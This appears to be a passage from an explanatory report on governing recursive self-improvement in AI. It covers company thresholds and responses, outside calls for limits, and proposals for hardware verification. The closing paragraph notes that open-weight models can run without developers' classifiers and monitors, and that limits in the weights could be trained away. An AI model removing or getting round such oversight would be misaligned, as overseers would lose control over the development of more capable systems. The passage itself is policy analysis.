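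OpenAI and Google DeepMind set similar thresholds in their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI's first threshold was a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, and the main response was tighter security. Its higher threshold was fully automating AI research, or producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's main responses were stronger protection for model weights and a safety review before large internal deployments. A halt would delay a more capable model, but neither company proposed building models that cannot do AI research.

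### Calls for limits from outside the companies

In September 2026 a group of heads of state called for international control of the most advanced AI models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, responded on 28 September by demanding faster action. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement* (Brakel, 2026), a statement by the institute's policy director, asks governments to press companies to limit the practice until research has made it safe. Brakel credits the demand to Volker Türk, the United Nations' human rights chief. The statement also supports binding independent oversight and opposes any legal shield for AI companies.

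These are demands for rules about how companies use AI, not for a different kind of AI. The most technical proposal in the statement is more investment in hardware that could verify compliance with an international agreement, including one between the United States and China. This would change the design of chips or data centres and could make a rule harder to break secretly, but the models running on them could stay the same.

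Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the institute has since criticised Anthropic by name for racing towards AI that can build itself. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company reasons that rules against releasing dangerous models may need to be combined with rules on how fast research proceeds. Its voluntary delays and waiting periods are early examples of such rules.

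The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, is working on where limits should begin. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. The distinction is useful to regulators because a rule covering every use of AI in AI research would cover most of what the leading companies do. The institute's wider project aims to develop governance and oversight for models capable of self-improvement, which again means controlling an ability the models have.

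Lambert wants a strong supply of open models that people can inspect, modify and control themselves. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without the developer's classifiers, monitors or waiting periods. A developer's limit on using an open model for self-improvement would therefore have to be in the weights and survive further training by people who wanted to remove it.
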